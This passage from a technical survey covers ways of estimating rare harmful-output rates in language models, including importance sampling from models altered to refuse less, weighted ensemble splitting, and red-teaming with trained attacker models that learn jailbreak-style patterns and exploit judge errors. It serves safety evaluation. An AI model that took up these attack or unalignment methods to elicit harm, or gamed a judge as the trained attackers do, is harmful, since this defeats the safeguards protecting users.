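The recorded activations allow a partial check of the fitted distribution. After five levels, the sampler estimates the probability of exceeding the current threshold as 0.4^5, or about 1%, so roughly 670 of the 65,536 real activations should lie above it. If the actual count is 50 or 3,000, the fitted distribution is already wrong. By the tenth level the expected count is about seven, and the estimates for the remaining 13 levels needed to reach a one-in-a-billion event depend only on the shape of the fitted tail.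 The extreme activations the sampler finds also may not correspond to any prompt, which Parulekar and Liu acknowledge as a limit of every method of this kind.

### Correcting the target with labelled examples

One response to a mismatched target is to measure the mismatch. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *SCARCE*, use splitting with MCMC to estimate how often jailbreaks succeed when a small fraction of users are attackers. Their score is geometric. It measures how close a conversation's internal representation in Llama-Guard-3-8B, a model that classifies text as safe or unsafe, lies to those of known failures. The region near known failures isn't the same as the set of real jailbreaks, so they multiply its estimated probability by

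precision / recall,

where precision is the share of the region that consists of real jailbreaks, and recall is the share of real jailbreaks that fall inside the region. Both come from labelled examples.

With this correction, the estimates differed from reference values by 2.6% on average for attacker fractions of at least one in a thousand. The reference values came from limited samples and had an uncertainty of about 28% in either direction, so they are too imprecise to establish an accuracy of 2.6%.

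Most of the estimate's accuracy may also come from the correction. Suppose an evaluator labels 100,000 conversations drawn from the distribution of interest and finds 100 jailbreaks. The region contains 150 of the conversations, 75 of them jailbreaks, so precision is 0.5 and recall is 0.75. If splitting correctly puts the region's probability at 0.0015, the corrected estimate is 0.0015 × 0.5/0.75 = 0.001. The labelled conversations already give this rate without splitting, since 100 in 100,000 is 0.001. Splitting adds information only if precision and recall carry over from a setting where jailbreaks are common enough to label, and precision falls as attackers become rarer. For a second style of attack, Wang and colleagues kept the score but refitted the correction, and the average error was 2.9%.

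They also prove a bound that stays valid if the evaluator stops at any level. It requires that no level's estimate is too high on average. MCMC that has reached its stationary distribution meets this requirement, but the requirement can also hold without stationarity. When it holds, the estimate has at most a 5% chance of ever exceeding 20 times the probability it is estimating. The bound limits only overestimates, so an estimate of one in a million would be compatible with a much higher rate.

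### Weighted Ensemble

Splitting doesn't need a fitted distribution if the model itself can make the copies differ. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) copy partly written responses and have the original model continue each copy. Copies of the same opening diverge because the model picks the next tokens at random. Weighted ensemble sampling comes from physics, where Huber and Kim introduced it in 1996 to simulate how proteins bind to each other.

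Each partial response has a weight, and the weights add up to 1. At regular checkpoints, the algorithm sorts the responses into groups, ideally by how likely they are to end in harm. It then copies responses in small groups and discards some from large groups so that every group has about the same number. Each group's total weight stays the same.

Suppose there are ten partial responses of weight 0.1. Nine have begun to refuse a request and one has begun to comply.

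| Group | Before | Total weight | After | New weight of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing | 9 responses | 0.9 | 5 responses | 0.18 |
| Complying | 1 response | 0.1 | 5 copies | 0.02 |

The model then finishes all ten responses. If two of the complying copies are harmful and no other response is, the estimate is 2 × 0.02 = 0.04. Without copying, there would have been only one complying response, and the estimate could only have been 0 or 0.1.

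After several rounds, the responses in a group can have unequal weights. Suppose a group has four places to fill and holds two responses, one with weight 0.18 and the other with weight 0.02. The total weight of 0.2 is split equally, so each new response gets 0.05. For each place, the algorithm picks a parent at random in proportion to weight, so it picks the lighter response with probability 10%. On average, the lighter response gets 0.4 copies, with a combined weight of 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.02, the same as before. About two times in three, it gets no copies and is discarded.

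### Why any grouping is unbiased

The same cancellation happens in every group. If a response of weight w belongs to a group with total weight W and n places, the expected weight of its copies is

n × (w/W) × (W/n) = w.

Neither the number of places nor the make-up of the group affects the result. The continuations come from the original model, so they don't change the expected amount of harm either. The estimate is therefore correct on average for any grouping rule, even a random one, and for any number of responses. Liu and colleagues prove this provided that the rule uses only what the algorithm has generated so far and every occupied group keeps at least one place. If a group lost all its places, its weight would vanish and the estimate would be too low.

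The grouping does affect the variance, which has two sources. One is the ordinary randomness of the model's continuations. The other is copying, and its contribution from each group is

(group's total weight)² × (variance of its members' chances of ending in harm) / (number of places).

If all members of a group have the same chance of ending in harm, it doesn't matter which ones survive, so copying adds no noise. In the last example, suppose the heavy response is certain to end harmlessly and the light one has a 50% chance of ending in harm. The group's expected contribution to the estimate is 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, but copying adds a standard deviation of 0.015. Putting the two responses in separate groups would remove that noise.

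Adding groups can increase the variance. When places are shared equally, splitting one group into parts with 90% and 10% of the weight raises that checkpoint's contribution to the variance by 64% if the split doesn't reduce the differences within groups, because half the places go to a tenth of the weight. Doubling the number of groups lowers the variance only if it cuts the sum of squared weight times within-group variance by more than half.

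### Results on toxic stories

The practical difficulty is judging a half-written text. A toxicity score measures how toxic a story already is, and early on almost every story scores the same. Liu and colleagues therefore clustered responses with similar internal activations at the first checkpoints and switched to the toxicity score later. The clusters only have to separate responses with different chances of becoming toxic, not predict toxicity itself.

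They tested this on TinyStories-33M, a small model trained on children's stories, and used a toxicity classifier to judge the outputs. For one prompt, they estimated the rate of toxic endings at 1.24 × 10^−5 from about a million direct samples. Each method was then run about 40 times, with a budget of 14,336 samples per run. The table also includes the values expected from direct sampling with the same budget, calculated from the harm rate. Estimates and standard deviations are in units of 10^−5.

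| Method | Mean estimate | Standard deviation between runs | Runs that gave zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, random groups | 2.14 | 7.0 | 91.2% |
| Weighted Ensemble, toxicity score only | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

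Twisted SMC learns a function that steers partial responses towards the event. LMTailRisk samples from a model altered to misbehave more often, an approach covered in the next section. Both reweight their samples afterwards.

Weighted Ensemble with activations almost never returned zero and had the smallest spread, but its gain over direct sampling was modest. Its variance was 2.2 times lower, so a run was as precise as about 31,000 direct samples instead of 14,336. Every other method had a larger spread than direct sampling with the same budget. The Weighted Ensemble version in the table is one of several that Liu and colleagues tried, and another had almost the same variance as direct sampling.

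The mean estimates don't show which method is most accurate. With a standard deviation of 2.0 between runs, the average of 40 runs has a standard error of about 0.3, a quarter of the rate. The reference is also uncertain by about 28%, because the million reference samples contained only about 13 toxic stories. The 4% error in the mean is therefore partly luck.

The gain is so small because the final responses share ancestors. In the best version, 77% of the final responses were toxic, and Liu and colleagues report an effective sample size of 752 for them. If the estimate were based on 752 independent toxic responses, it would vary between runs by about 4% of its mean. It varied by about 155%, as one would expect with fewer than one independent toxic response per run. The reported effective sample size corrects for unequal weights but evidently not for shared ancestry. Most of the toxic responses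 in a run probably descended from a few early openings, so the estimate depended on how many such openings happened to appear and how much weight they carried.

### Results on jailbreaks

The second test used harmful requests from StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark with its own judge. Each method drew 1,024 samples in each of five runs, and the reference came from 10,000 direct samples. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B in three categories of harm.

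| Estimated harm rate | Disinformation | Hate and harassment | Illegal goods |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2.59% | 3.79% | 0.25% |
| Weighted Ensemble, activations then score | 2.23% | 3.19% | 0.31% |
| Weighted Ensemble, judge's score only | 1.77% | 2.06% | 0.40% |
| LMTailRisk | 1.79% | 2.13% | 0.57% |
| Twisted SMC | 1.18% | 0.79% | 0% |

Weighted Ensemble with activations had the lowest relative errors in all three, at 14%, 16% and 26%, compared with 31%, 44% and 129% for LMTailRisk.

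Harmful outputs are not rare in the first two categories, and direct sampling would have done well on them. With 1,024 samples, its estimates have a standard deviation of 0.50 percentage points for disinformation and 0.60 for hate and harassment, compared with 0.52 and 0.76 for Weighted Ensemble. Weighted Ensemble was clearly more precise only for illegal goods, at 0.07 against 0.16, and five runs are a small basis for comparing standard deviations. The two competing methods can't have been working as intended in the first two categories, because their samples were harmful less often than the model's ordinary output, so beating them there is not strong evidence for Weighted Ensemble.

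Weighted Ensemble's weighted responses represent the original model's whole distribution, so an evaluator can reuse them when the definition of harm changes. This advantage is easier to establish because it follows from the algorithm. Liu and colleagues ran each method with a strict toxicity threshold and then relaxed it, which raised the true rate from 4.4 × 10^−5 to 2.9 × 10^−4. The estimates from the versions of Weighted Ensemble that use activations stayed within about 2% of the new rate. The estimates from Twisted SMC and LMTailRisk were about 60% too low, because those methods had concentrated their samples on the most toxic stories and produced too few of the milder ones that now counted.

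### What repeated runs reveal

Both kinds of splitting produce correlated samples, but repeated runs reveal more of the error in Weighted Ensemble than in the activation-space sampler. Weighted Ensemble has no chain that needs to mix and no fitted distribution that could be wrong. Its error is random, and averaging independent runs reduces it. For the toxic stories, getting the relative error down to 10% would take about 260 runs, or 3.7 million responses, compared with 8.1 million for direct sampling. The activation-space sampler gives a stable estimate after very few runs, but for some tokens that estimate is a thousand times too low, and averaging more runs wouldn't correct it.

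A few Weighted Ensemble runs can still give misleading results, because the algorithm can copy only what the model has already written. If all harmful answers begin with an opening that occurs once in a million responses, a run with 14,336 responses will miss it about 99% of the time. Ten runs would then most likely all give an estimate of zero, even though the method is unbiased.

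## Independent samples from a model made unsafe

If the original model almost never writes the opening of a harmful answer, an evaluator can sample from a different model that writes it often. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) alter a model's internal activations so that it refuses less, sample responses from the altered model, and reweight them to estimate the original model's harm rate for one prompt. This is the LMTailRisk method from the tests of Weighted Ensemble. Each response is generated from scratch, so the responses are independent, with no chain that has to mix and no shared ancestors. The estimate's accuracy depends instead on whether the altered model fails in the same ways as the original.

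### The estimator and its weights

The estimate for a prompt is an importance-sampling average over responses sampled from the altered model. Each harmful response counts as its weight, which is its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the altered model, and each harmless response counts as zero.

A response's weight is the product of one ratio per token, so small differences between the models compound. If the original model gives every token of a 200-token answer a probability 5% lower than the altered model does, the answer's weight is 0.95^200, or about 1/28,500. Weights can differ enormously between responses, which makes the estimate noisy.

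Angell and colleagues keep the two models close in two ways. They can mix the altered model's token probabilities with the original's, and they can let the original model take over after the first few tokens, so that every later ratio is 1. If the original model supplies half of the mixture and takes over after ten tokens, no weight can exceed 2^10, or 1,024. They use a pilot run on 10% of the prompts to choose the strength of the alteration, the mixture and the handover point. They favour settings that make the harmful responses found in the pilot most probable, counting responses with large weights more heavily. They then use the same setting for all prompts.

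The method requires access to the model's weights, so an outside evaluator who can only send prompts to a commercial model cannot use it.

### Agreement with direct sampling

The main test used five openly available models and 313 harmful requests from StrongREJECT, without jailbreaks. The benchmark's judge scores each response from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and Angell and colleagues counted responses scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. They first drew 10,000 responses to each request at temperature 1 and compared them with a single greedy response, in which the model always picks its most probable token.

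| Requests with a harmful response | One greedy response | 10,000 sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

They then estimated each request's harm rate from 1,000 responses by the altered model. For most requests, the estimate was close to the share of harmful responses among the 10,000 direct samples. They report that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than direct sampling and can estimate rates near 10^−4 from 500 samples. At that rate, 500 direct samples would include no harmful responses 95% of the time, and a single harmful response would give an estimate 20 times too high.

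A second test measured sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and hallucination in two of the models. It used 20 ordinary prompts for each trait, and another language model judged the responses. Reweighting was at least as accurate as direct sampling at every sample size, and its advantage was larger for sycophancy, the rarer trait.

The reference values limit how much the agreement can show. One harmful response in 10,000 gives an estimated rate of 10^−4, with a 95% interval from 2.5 × 10^−6 to 5.6 × 10^−4. Angell and colleagues excluded requests with no harmful response in the reference sample, which left about 56 of the 313 requests for Olmo-3-7B. This selection also biases the comparison at low rates. A request with a true rate of 10^−5 has about a 10% chance of being included. If it is included, its reference value is at least ten times too high, so a correct estimate would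 look at least ten times too low.

The method also produces far smaller estimates, which cannot be checked against any reference. Angell and colleagues had another model write 25 paraphrases of each of 309 requests and estimated the harm rate for every wording. For one request to Phi-4, the estimate was 5.0 × 10^−12 for the original wording and 1.5 × 10^−3 for the worst paraphrase. Direct sampling broadly supports the high estimates. In a subset of 100 requests, sampling 100 responses to each wording produced at least one harmful response from Phi-4 for 5% of the original wordings and 31% of the worst paraphrases. There is no comparable support for an estimate of 5 × 10^−12, which could also result if the altered model never wrote the kind of harmful answer that the original usually gives.

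### A form of harm that the altered model misses

Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, split the error of a reweighted estimate into two parts. Write r for the share of the altered model's responses that are harmful and N for the number of samples. Then

(standard error / harm rate)² = [(1 − r) + D] / (r × N).

The first part, 1 − r, is small when the altered model produces harm often. The second, D, is the chi-square divergence between the original model's mix of harmful responses and the altered model's. It is zero if the alteration makes every harmful response more likely by the same factor. With r = 0.5 and D = 0, 500 samples give a relative standard error of 4.5%, whatever the original model's harm rate. If that rate is 10^−4, direct sampling would need about 5 million samples to match this.

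Evaluators usually monitor the spread of the weights through a weighted effective sample size,

(sum of the weights)² / (sum of the squared weights).

Four equal weights give an effective sample size of 4. Weights of 100, 1, 1 and 1 give 1.06, because one response determines almost the whole estimate. This measure accounts for unequal weights, whereas the effective sample size of a Markov chain accounts for autocorrelation.

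The weighted effective sample size can be high even when the estimate is badly wrong. This can happen, for example, when a model's harmful outputs take two forms, A and B, with a total probability of 10^−4, and the altered model produces the rarer form much more often than the other.

| Response | Original model | Altered model | Weight | Expected in 500 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Form A | 0.000001 | 0.5 | 0.000002 | 250 |
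| Form B | 0.000099 | 0.000001 | 99 | 0.0005 |
| Harmless | 0.9999 | about 0.5 | 2 | 250 |

A typical run contains about 250 responses of form A and none of form B, so the estimate is 250 × 0.000002 / 500 = 10^−6. This is a hundred times too low, yet its apparent standard error is only about 4.5% of the estimate. The effective sample size is 250 for the harmful responses, because they all have the same weight, and about 250 for all 500 responses. Another common check is whether the weights average 1. They do, because the missing form B would add only 0.0001 to the average.

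The estimator is still unbiased because rare overestimates exactly offset the usual underestimates. In about one run in 2,000, a response of form B appears with its weight of 99 and pushes the estimate to about 0.2, roughly 2,000 times too high. The true variance is 98 times that of direct sampling with the same number of samples, but an evaluator with one run has no sign of it. Yang and colleagues give the same warning about their own method, in which forms of the event that never appear in the sample can make D arbitrarily large while the observed effective sample size stays high.

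The pilot run doesn't solve this problem either, because it selects settings using the harmful responses already found. If none of the settings tried produces form B, the pilot run has no way to favour one that would.

An evaluator can keep every response's weight at or below 2 by drawing half of the responses from the original model and dividing by the average of the two models' probabilities. The variance is then at most about twice that of direct sampling. But a run of 500 still has only a 2.5% chance of containing form B. About 30,000 samples from the original model would have a 95% chance of containing it, but the model was altered to avoid such large samples. Comparing estimates from two models altered in different ways requires fewer samples. If the estimates differ by more than random error can explain, at least one has probably missed something, although agreement doesn't rule out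 a form that both miss.

### Training the altered model

Angell and colleagues need examples of the harmful behaviour to alter the model and some harmful responses in the pilot to tune it. For very rare failures, an evaluator may have neither. Yang and colleagues instead train a copy of the model to make the failure more likely, guided by a score that rises before the failure occurs. A penalty keeps the copy close to the original, and training strengthens it whenever the weighted effective sample size falls below a target. After training, they draw fresh responses from the copy and reweight them as before.

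The guiding score must be high for every form of the event. If it is also high for some harmless responses, the evaluator wastes samples on them, but the estimate excludes them because they don't meet the event's definition. If the score is low for an important harmful form, training may make that form less likely, as happened to form B.

Yang and colleagues tested this on GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2, with 319 events such as a particular word appearing in the next 10, 30 or 50 tokens. Reference values for these events can be estimated without ever seeing the word. At each step of an ordinary response, the model computes the probability that the word comes next. Adding up these probabilities until the word first appears, or to the end of the window if it never does, gives a sum that averages to exactly the event's probability over many responses. If the word has a probability of 2 × 10^−11 at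 each of 50 steps, for example, a single response contributes 10^−9. The reference values for the rarest words have relative standard errors of about 1%, far smaller than those for the rarest tokens in Wu and Hilton's benchmark.

Yang and colleagues measured how many samples each method needed for 95% of its estimates to fall within a factor of ten of the reference. For words with probabilities between 10^−8 and 10^−7 in 50-token responses from GPT-2 Small, the trained copies needed about 1,100 samples on average, compared with about 92 million for direct sampling. Even with training included, direct sampling took about 950 times as much compute. With 128 samples after training, 95% of the estimates for GPT-2 Small's rarest words were within a factor of about 15 of the reference.

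They also compared their method with Dorman and colleagues' random walk over completions. Given 1.38 times the compute, the walk produced no hits for words rarer than about 10^−5. They did not run Angell and colleagues' method because it needs examples, so there is no direct comparison between the two ways of altering a model.

Events that could occur in more ways were harder to estimate. Yang and colleagues required three words to appear in a ten-token response, either in a fixed order or in any of the six possible orders.

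| Event | Probability | Direct samples | Samples after training | Compute saving, training included |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the, was, people, in order | 1.0 × 10^−4 | 28,999 | 256 | 0.42-fold |
| the, was, village, any order | 8.1 × 10^−5 | 37,162 | 640 | 0.56-fold |
| the, was, connect, in order | 1.3 × 10^−6 | 2,402,465 | 1,152 | 35-fold |
| the, was, connect, any order | 3.7 × 10^−6 | 804,821 | 4,096 | 11-fold |

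With the words "the", "was" and "connect", the any-order event is three times as common as the ordered one but needs 3.6 times as many samples. The first two rows show that training uses more compute than it saves at rates near 10^−4. Angell and colleagues avoid most of this compute by using the same altered model for every prompt, while Yang and colleagues train a new copy for each event.

Harmful text would be a harder test than any of these events. When the event is the appearance of a particular word, training can raise that word's probability at every step. Harmful advice has no similarly complete training signal, because it can take many forms that nobody has listed in advance.

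### Extrapolating between two models

Logit-path extrapolation, a method from May 2026, uses a less safe model without reweighting its responses. The evaluator blends the logits (raw scores for possible next tokens) of the original model and the less safe one, and samples from several blends in which harmful answers are common. The evaluator then plots the logarithm of each blend's harm rate against the original model's share of the blend. The points often lie close to a straight line, which the evaluator extends to a share of 100% to estimate the original model's harm rate. For example, if blends with shares of 40%, 50% and 60% have harm rates of 10%, 3.2% and 1%, the estimate is 10^−4.

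Its developers report that the method needed up to 30 times fewer responses than direct sampling on the model Qwen 3 4B. They took prompts that gave no harmful answer in 100 responses and tried to predict which would give at least one in 100,000. The score measured only how well the estimates ranked those prompts above the rest, so dividing every estimate by 100 would not change it. The 30-fold saving therefore applies to finding the riskier prompts, and is little evidence that the estimated rates are accurate. The method also beat importance sampling in this test, but the importance sampler drew directly from the less safe model, without the tuning that Angell and colleagues use.

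The main objection is that the less safe model may fail in different ways from the original. The two forms of harm in the earlier example show this if the whole answer is treated as one choice.

| Original model's share of the blend | Form A | Form B | Total harm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 5.9% | 0.0004% | 5.9% |
| 50% | 0.10% | 0.0014% | 0.10% |
| 80% | 0.0016% | 0.0045% | 0.0061% |
| 100% | 0.0001% | 0.0099% | 0.01% |

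Up to a share of 50%, nearly all the harm is of form A, and the points lie almost exactly on a line. Extending this line to the original model gives a harm rate of about 10^−6, the same hundredfold underestimate that reweighting gave. The real curve flattens between 50% and 100%, but harm is too rare there for a small sample to show this.

Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, provide some evidence on how much this matters in practice. They exaggerate the difference between a model before and after safety fine-tuning, moving past the earlier model until failures become common. They need labelled responses from only one point on this path, because the slope of the line equals the average rate at which the log-probabilities of the sampled failures change along the path. In one example, the model should compare two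 secret codes without leaking information through the running time. Of 1,024 responses sampled at the chosen point, 124 were failures, which was enough to estimate both the rate and the slope.

Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements, for failure rates down to about 10^−5. Reichherzer and colleagues also reweighted the same responses, and this was more accurate for short pieces of code, which could fail in only one way. Longer functions failed in several ways, which the exaggerated model didn't always reproduce. For these, reweighting was sometimes far off, and extrapolation avoided the largest errors. Extrapolation assumes only that the total failure rate keeps following its trend, so it can work even if the sample lacks some forms of failure, as long as one form hasn't come to dominate as A did.

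### When most alarms are false

The calculations so far count a response as harmful if the judge flags it, which doesn't work when the true rate is very low. Suppose the true rate is 10^−5, and the judge flags 90% of harmful responses and one in 1,000 harmless ones. Out of a million responses from the original model, ten are harmful. The judge flags nine of these and about 1,000 harmless responses, so fewer than 1% of the flagged responses are harmful, and the reported rate is about a hundred times too high.

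Reweighting leaves this average error unchanged but concentrates it in fewer runs. Suppose the altered model produces harmless responses half the time, each with a weight of about 2, and the harmful half has the right mix of forms. In 500 samples, the judge has a 22% chance of wrongly flagging at least one harmless response. Each false alarm adds 2/500, or 0.004, to the estimate, which is 400 times the true rate. The other 78% of runs give an estimate close to 10^−5.

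False alarms therefore tend to have large weights, and a person can read the few flagged responses that contribute most to the estimate. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar check at Pinterest, which uses weighted samples to measure how often users see content that breaks the rules. When the measured rate jumps, experts review the most influential flagged items before anyone accepts the change as real. Discarding flagged responses just because they have large weights would be a mistake, since a real harm that the altered model rarely produces, such as form B, has a large weight too.

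The standard correction, which Dobi and colleagues also use, solves the earlier formula for the expected reported rate to recover the true one:

true rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR),

where FPR and TPR are again the judge's false-positive and true-positive rates. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) estimates both from a small set of responses with human labels. At low harm rates, a small set is not enough. With 10,000 harmless responses and a true FPR of 0.001, the estimate of the FPR has a standard error of about 0.0003, which is 30 times the harm rate being measured. The corrected rate would often be negative. Reducing the error to half the harm rate would take about 40 million labelled harmless responses.

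The labelled responses must also come from the right distribution. Dobi and colleagues draw the items for human review with the same sampling design as the main estimate, because a judge may make more mistakes on items with large weights, and test cases chosen for convenience would then give the wrong correction. For an altered model, this means having people label some of its own responses and applying the same importance weights to the judge's errors.

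The StrongREJECT judge's false-positive rate on ordinary refusals must be much lower than one in 1,000. At that rate, it would have flagged about ten of the 10,000 responses to nearly every request, but it flagged none for 82% of the requests to Olmo-3-7B. If the false-positive rate was the same for every request, it was at most about 2 × 10^−5. That is low enough to measure harm rates well above 10^−4, but at a harm rate of 10^−5, false positives could still outnumber true positives. The agreement between reweighting and direct sampling doesn't rule this out, because both used the same judge.

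Harmful responses that the judge misses are harder to correct for. The altered model supplies plenty of harmful responses for measuring the judge's catch rate, but they may mostly take different forms from the original model's. If the altered model mostly produces form A, the original model mostly produces form B, and the judge detects only form A, the measured catch rate will be high and the corrected estimate will still leave out most of the original model's harmful responses.

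## Red-teaming with a trained attacker

In red-teaming, a person or another model writes prompts to try to make the tested model fail. Evaluators usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that a judge counts as successful. When the attacker is a model that learns from its successes, this rate can rise more than tenfold without any change in the tested model.

Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) showed this in *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, using a chatbot built on Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. Gopher also wrote the questions, and a smaller model judged whether each reply was offensive. They began with plain sampling, having Gopher continue a list headed "List of questions to ask someone" until they had half a million different questions. The chatbot gave offensive replies to 3.7% of them.

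They then steered the question writer towards questions that drew offensive replies. They showed it earlier questions, favouring those that had worked, then trained it on the successful ones, and finally used reinforcement learning to reward it for success. They tried three strengths of a penalty that kept the reinforcement-trained version close to its starting point.

| Source of the questions | Offensive replies | Three-word sequences that were unique |
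|---|---|---|
| Plain sampling | 3.7% | 70.5% |
| Sampling with earlier questions as examples | 7.7% | 66.8% |
| Training on successful questions | 8.7% | 61.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, strongest penalty | 13.9% | 60.5% |
| Reinforcement learning, middle penalty | 27.7% | 33.3% |
| Reinforcement learning, weakest penalty | 42.3% | 23.3% |
| Paid human adversaries | 11.7% | 69.1% |

At the weakest penalty, the attacker kept repeating one pattern that worked. The word "invisible" appeared in 78% of its questions, as in asking what the chatbot would do if it were invisible.

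### Success and variety in later studies

More recent studies often train the attacker and the defending model together. In *Learning to Attack and Defend* (Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues, 2026), an attacker trained this way also lost variety. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) reproduced the loss in three training runs. In each of 24 iterations, the attacker wrote 16 attacks for each of 96 harmful requests and learned from which ones succeeded. After every second iteration, the defender learned to refuse a sample of the successful attacks. The median share of successful attacks rose from 4.2% in the first three iterations to 40.1% in the last three.

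Tava measured variety with embeddings, which represent each text as a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings lie close together. By the end, the average distance between attacks on the same request had fallen to between 60% and 64% of its original value. The share of near-duplicates rose from at most 4.5% to between 13% and 21%.

A follow-up, Tava's *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), looked for the cause of the attacker's loss of variety. The cause is more likely to be the reward, which counted only success, than the defender learning to block all but a few attacks. Successful attacks were more alike than attacks in general from the first iteration, so an attacker that imitates its successes produces less varied attacks. The attacker also lost variety sooner against a defender that never changed. After 12 iterations, its spread was 0.50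 of the original against the fixed defender and 0.89 against the learning one, though both ended near 0.5.

The study ran each version only once, so the difference at iteration 12 may be partly due to chance. The embedding measure also exaggerates the loss somewhat, because longer texts tend to look more alike and the attacks grew longer. Adjusted for length, the final spreads were 0.57 and 0.68.

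Some measures of variety fail to detect the narrowing. In the last four iterations against the learning defender, between 83% and 88% of the attacks began with the same four words. Yet the difference between pairs of attacks, measured by comparing their three-word sequences, hardly changed during training. Four shared words make only two shared three-word sequences, so two 50-word attacks with the same opening and nothing else in common would still count as 98% different. Counting three-word sequences did reveal the repetition in Perez and colleagues' questions, which were much shorter.

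Other studies try to preserve variety in the attacker's prompts during training. *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (2026) rewarded variety directly. The attacker succeeded slightly less often on the kinds of request used in training and more often on other kinds, but training collapsed with some settings. *Stable-GFlowNet* (2026) builds on a method that trains the attacker to write each prompt with a probability proportional to its reward. In theory this covers every kind of successful attack, but a common version of the earlier method was unstable and still settled on a few patterns.

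### What an attack success rate estimates

Even a varied attacker doesn't write the prompts that users write. Let h(x) be the harm rate of prompt x and q(x) the probability that the attacker writes it. With one reply per attack, the attack success rate estimates

Σ q(x) × h(x),

which is the average harm rate over the attacker's own distribution of prompts instead of the users'. Training changes q, so the attack success rate moves even if every h(x) stays the same.

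| Kind of prompt | Harm rate | Share under plain sampling | Share after training | Share among users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1% | 80% | 10% | 99% |
| Awkward | 10% | 18% | 10% | 0.99% |
| Attacker's favourite pattern | 50% | 2% | 80% | 0.01% |
| **Average harm rate** | | **3.6%** | **41.1%** | **1.1%** |

In this invented example, the same model has a harm rate of 3.6%, 41.1% or 1.1%, depending on who writes the prompts. Blocking the pattern the trained attacker uses most would remove almost all of its successes but lower the rate for users by only 0.005 percentage points.

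A success rate pooled over the attempts made during training is even harder to interpret. Across Tava's first three runs, 25.3% of the 110,592 attacks succeeded. This average mixes 24 successive attackers and 12 successive defenders from each run, so it isn't the success rate of any one attacker against any one defender.

The average success rate is also much less precise than one would expect from the number of attacks. If all the attacks were independent, its standard error would be 0.13 percentage points. But the attacks in a run share a training history, and the three runs had success rates of 33.5%, 17.3% and 25.2%. Treating each run as a single observation gives a standard error of 4.7 points and a 95% interval of about 5% to 45% for the average over many such runs.

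Training can also make the judge less reliable. The reward is the judge's verdict, so an attacker learns to exploit the judge's mistakes as readily as the model's failures. Suppose a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless replies overall, but half of the harmless replies to one odd kind of prompt. An attacker that finds these prompts can reach a 50% success rate without eliciting a single harmful reply. Tava used the same judge for the reward and the reported success rates, with no human check. Perez and colleagues advise using a judge with many false positives only to suggest candidates, which other classifiers or people then verify.

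### Conditions for a rate that applies to users

To turn attack results into a harm rate for users, an evaluator needs:

1. an attacker that stays fixed during the test, or the probability with which each version of the attacker wrote each prompt,
2. attacks that cover every kind of prompt through which users meet the failure, and
3. a record of every attempt, including failed, repeated and invalid ones.

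Perez and colleagues' plain sampler nearly meets the first condition, because it didn't learn during the test. They also used it to write 100,000 questions asking for a home address. Only one reply matched their search pattern for addresses, and that address appeared to be made up. If no reply contained a real address, the 3/n rule gives an upper bound of 0.003%, but only for questions from that sampler.

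Their procedure discards repeated questions, which departs from the third condition. Common questions then count no more than rare ones, so the 3.7% isn't quite the rate under the sampler's distribution. Chouldechova and colleagues warn that flaws in an attack success rate often can't be corrected afterwards unless the evaluator logged the data in fine detail.

If the probabilities are known, the evaluator can reweight the attempts to match the users' distribution, as with samples from an altered model. The invented example shows why the second condition still matters. In 1,000 attempts, the trained attacker would cause about 411 failures. About 400 would come from the pattern it uses most and add 0.005 percentage points in total to the reweighted estimate. About one would come from the 100 ordinary prompts and add 0.99 points, or 90% of the estimate. In 37% of such tests, no ordinary prompt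 would cause a failure, and the estimate would be about 0.1% instead of 1.1%.

The evaluator rarely knows how likely real users are to send each prompt. Weighting by kind of prompt requires only the share of users' prompts that belong to each kind, which the evaluator could get from usage records. This method assumes that, within each kind, the attacker's prompts cause failures as often as users' prompts do. An attacker trained to cause failures will tend to violate that assumption because it favours the most effective prompts of every kind.

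### The probability of failure types not yet seen

A list of the failures found so far doesn't show how much has been missed. The Good-Turing estimate addresses this by counting the types that have appeared exactly once, called singletons:

probability of unseen failure types ≈ (failure types seen exactly once) / (number of samples).

If 12 types of failure appear exactly once in 1,000 independent outputs, the next output has about a 12/1,000, or 1.2%, chance of being a new type of failure. *Besting Good–Turing* (2025) recounts that the statistician I. J. Good published this method in 1953, reporting on wartime code-breaking work with Alan Turing.

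The formula follows from a short calculation, which *Forking* (2026) gives in general form. If a type has probability p, the probability that it is absent from n draws and then appears in the next one is p(1 − p)^n. The probability that it appears exactly once in n + 1 draws is n + 1 times that, because its one appearance can come at any of the n + 1 positions. Summing both probabilities over all types shows that the expected unseen probability after n draws equals the expected number of singletons in n + 1 draws, divided by n + 1.

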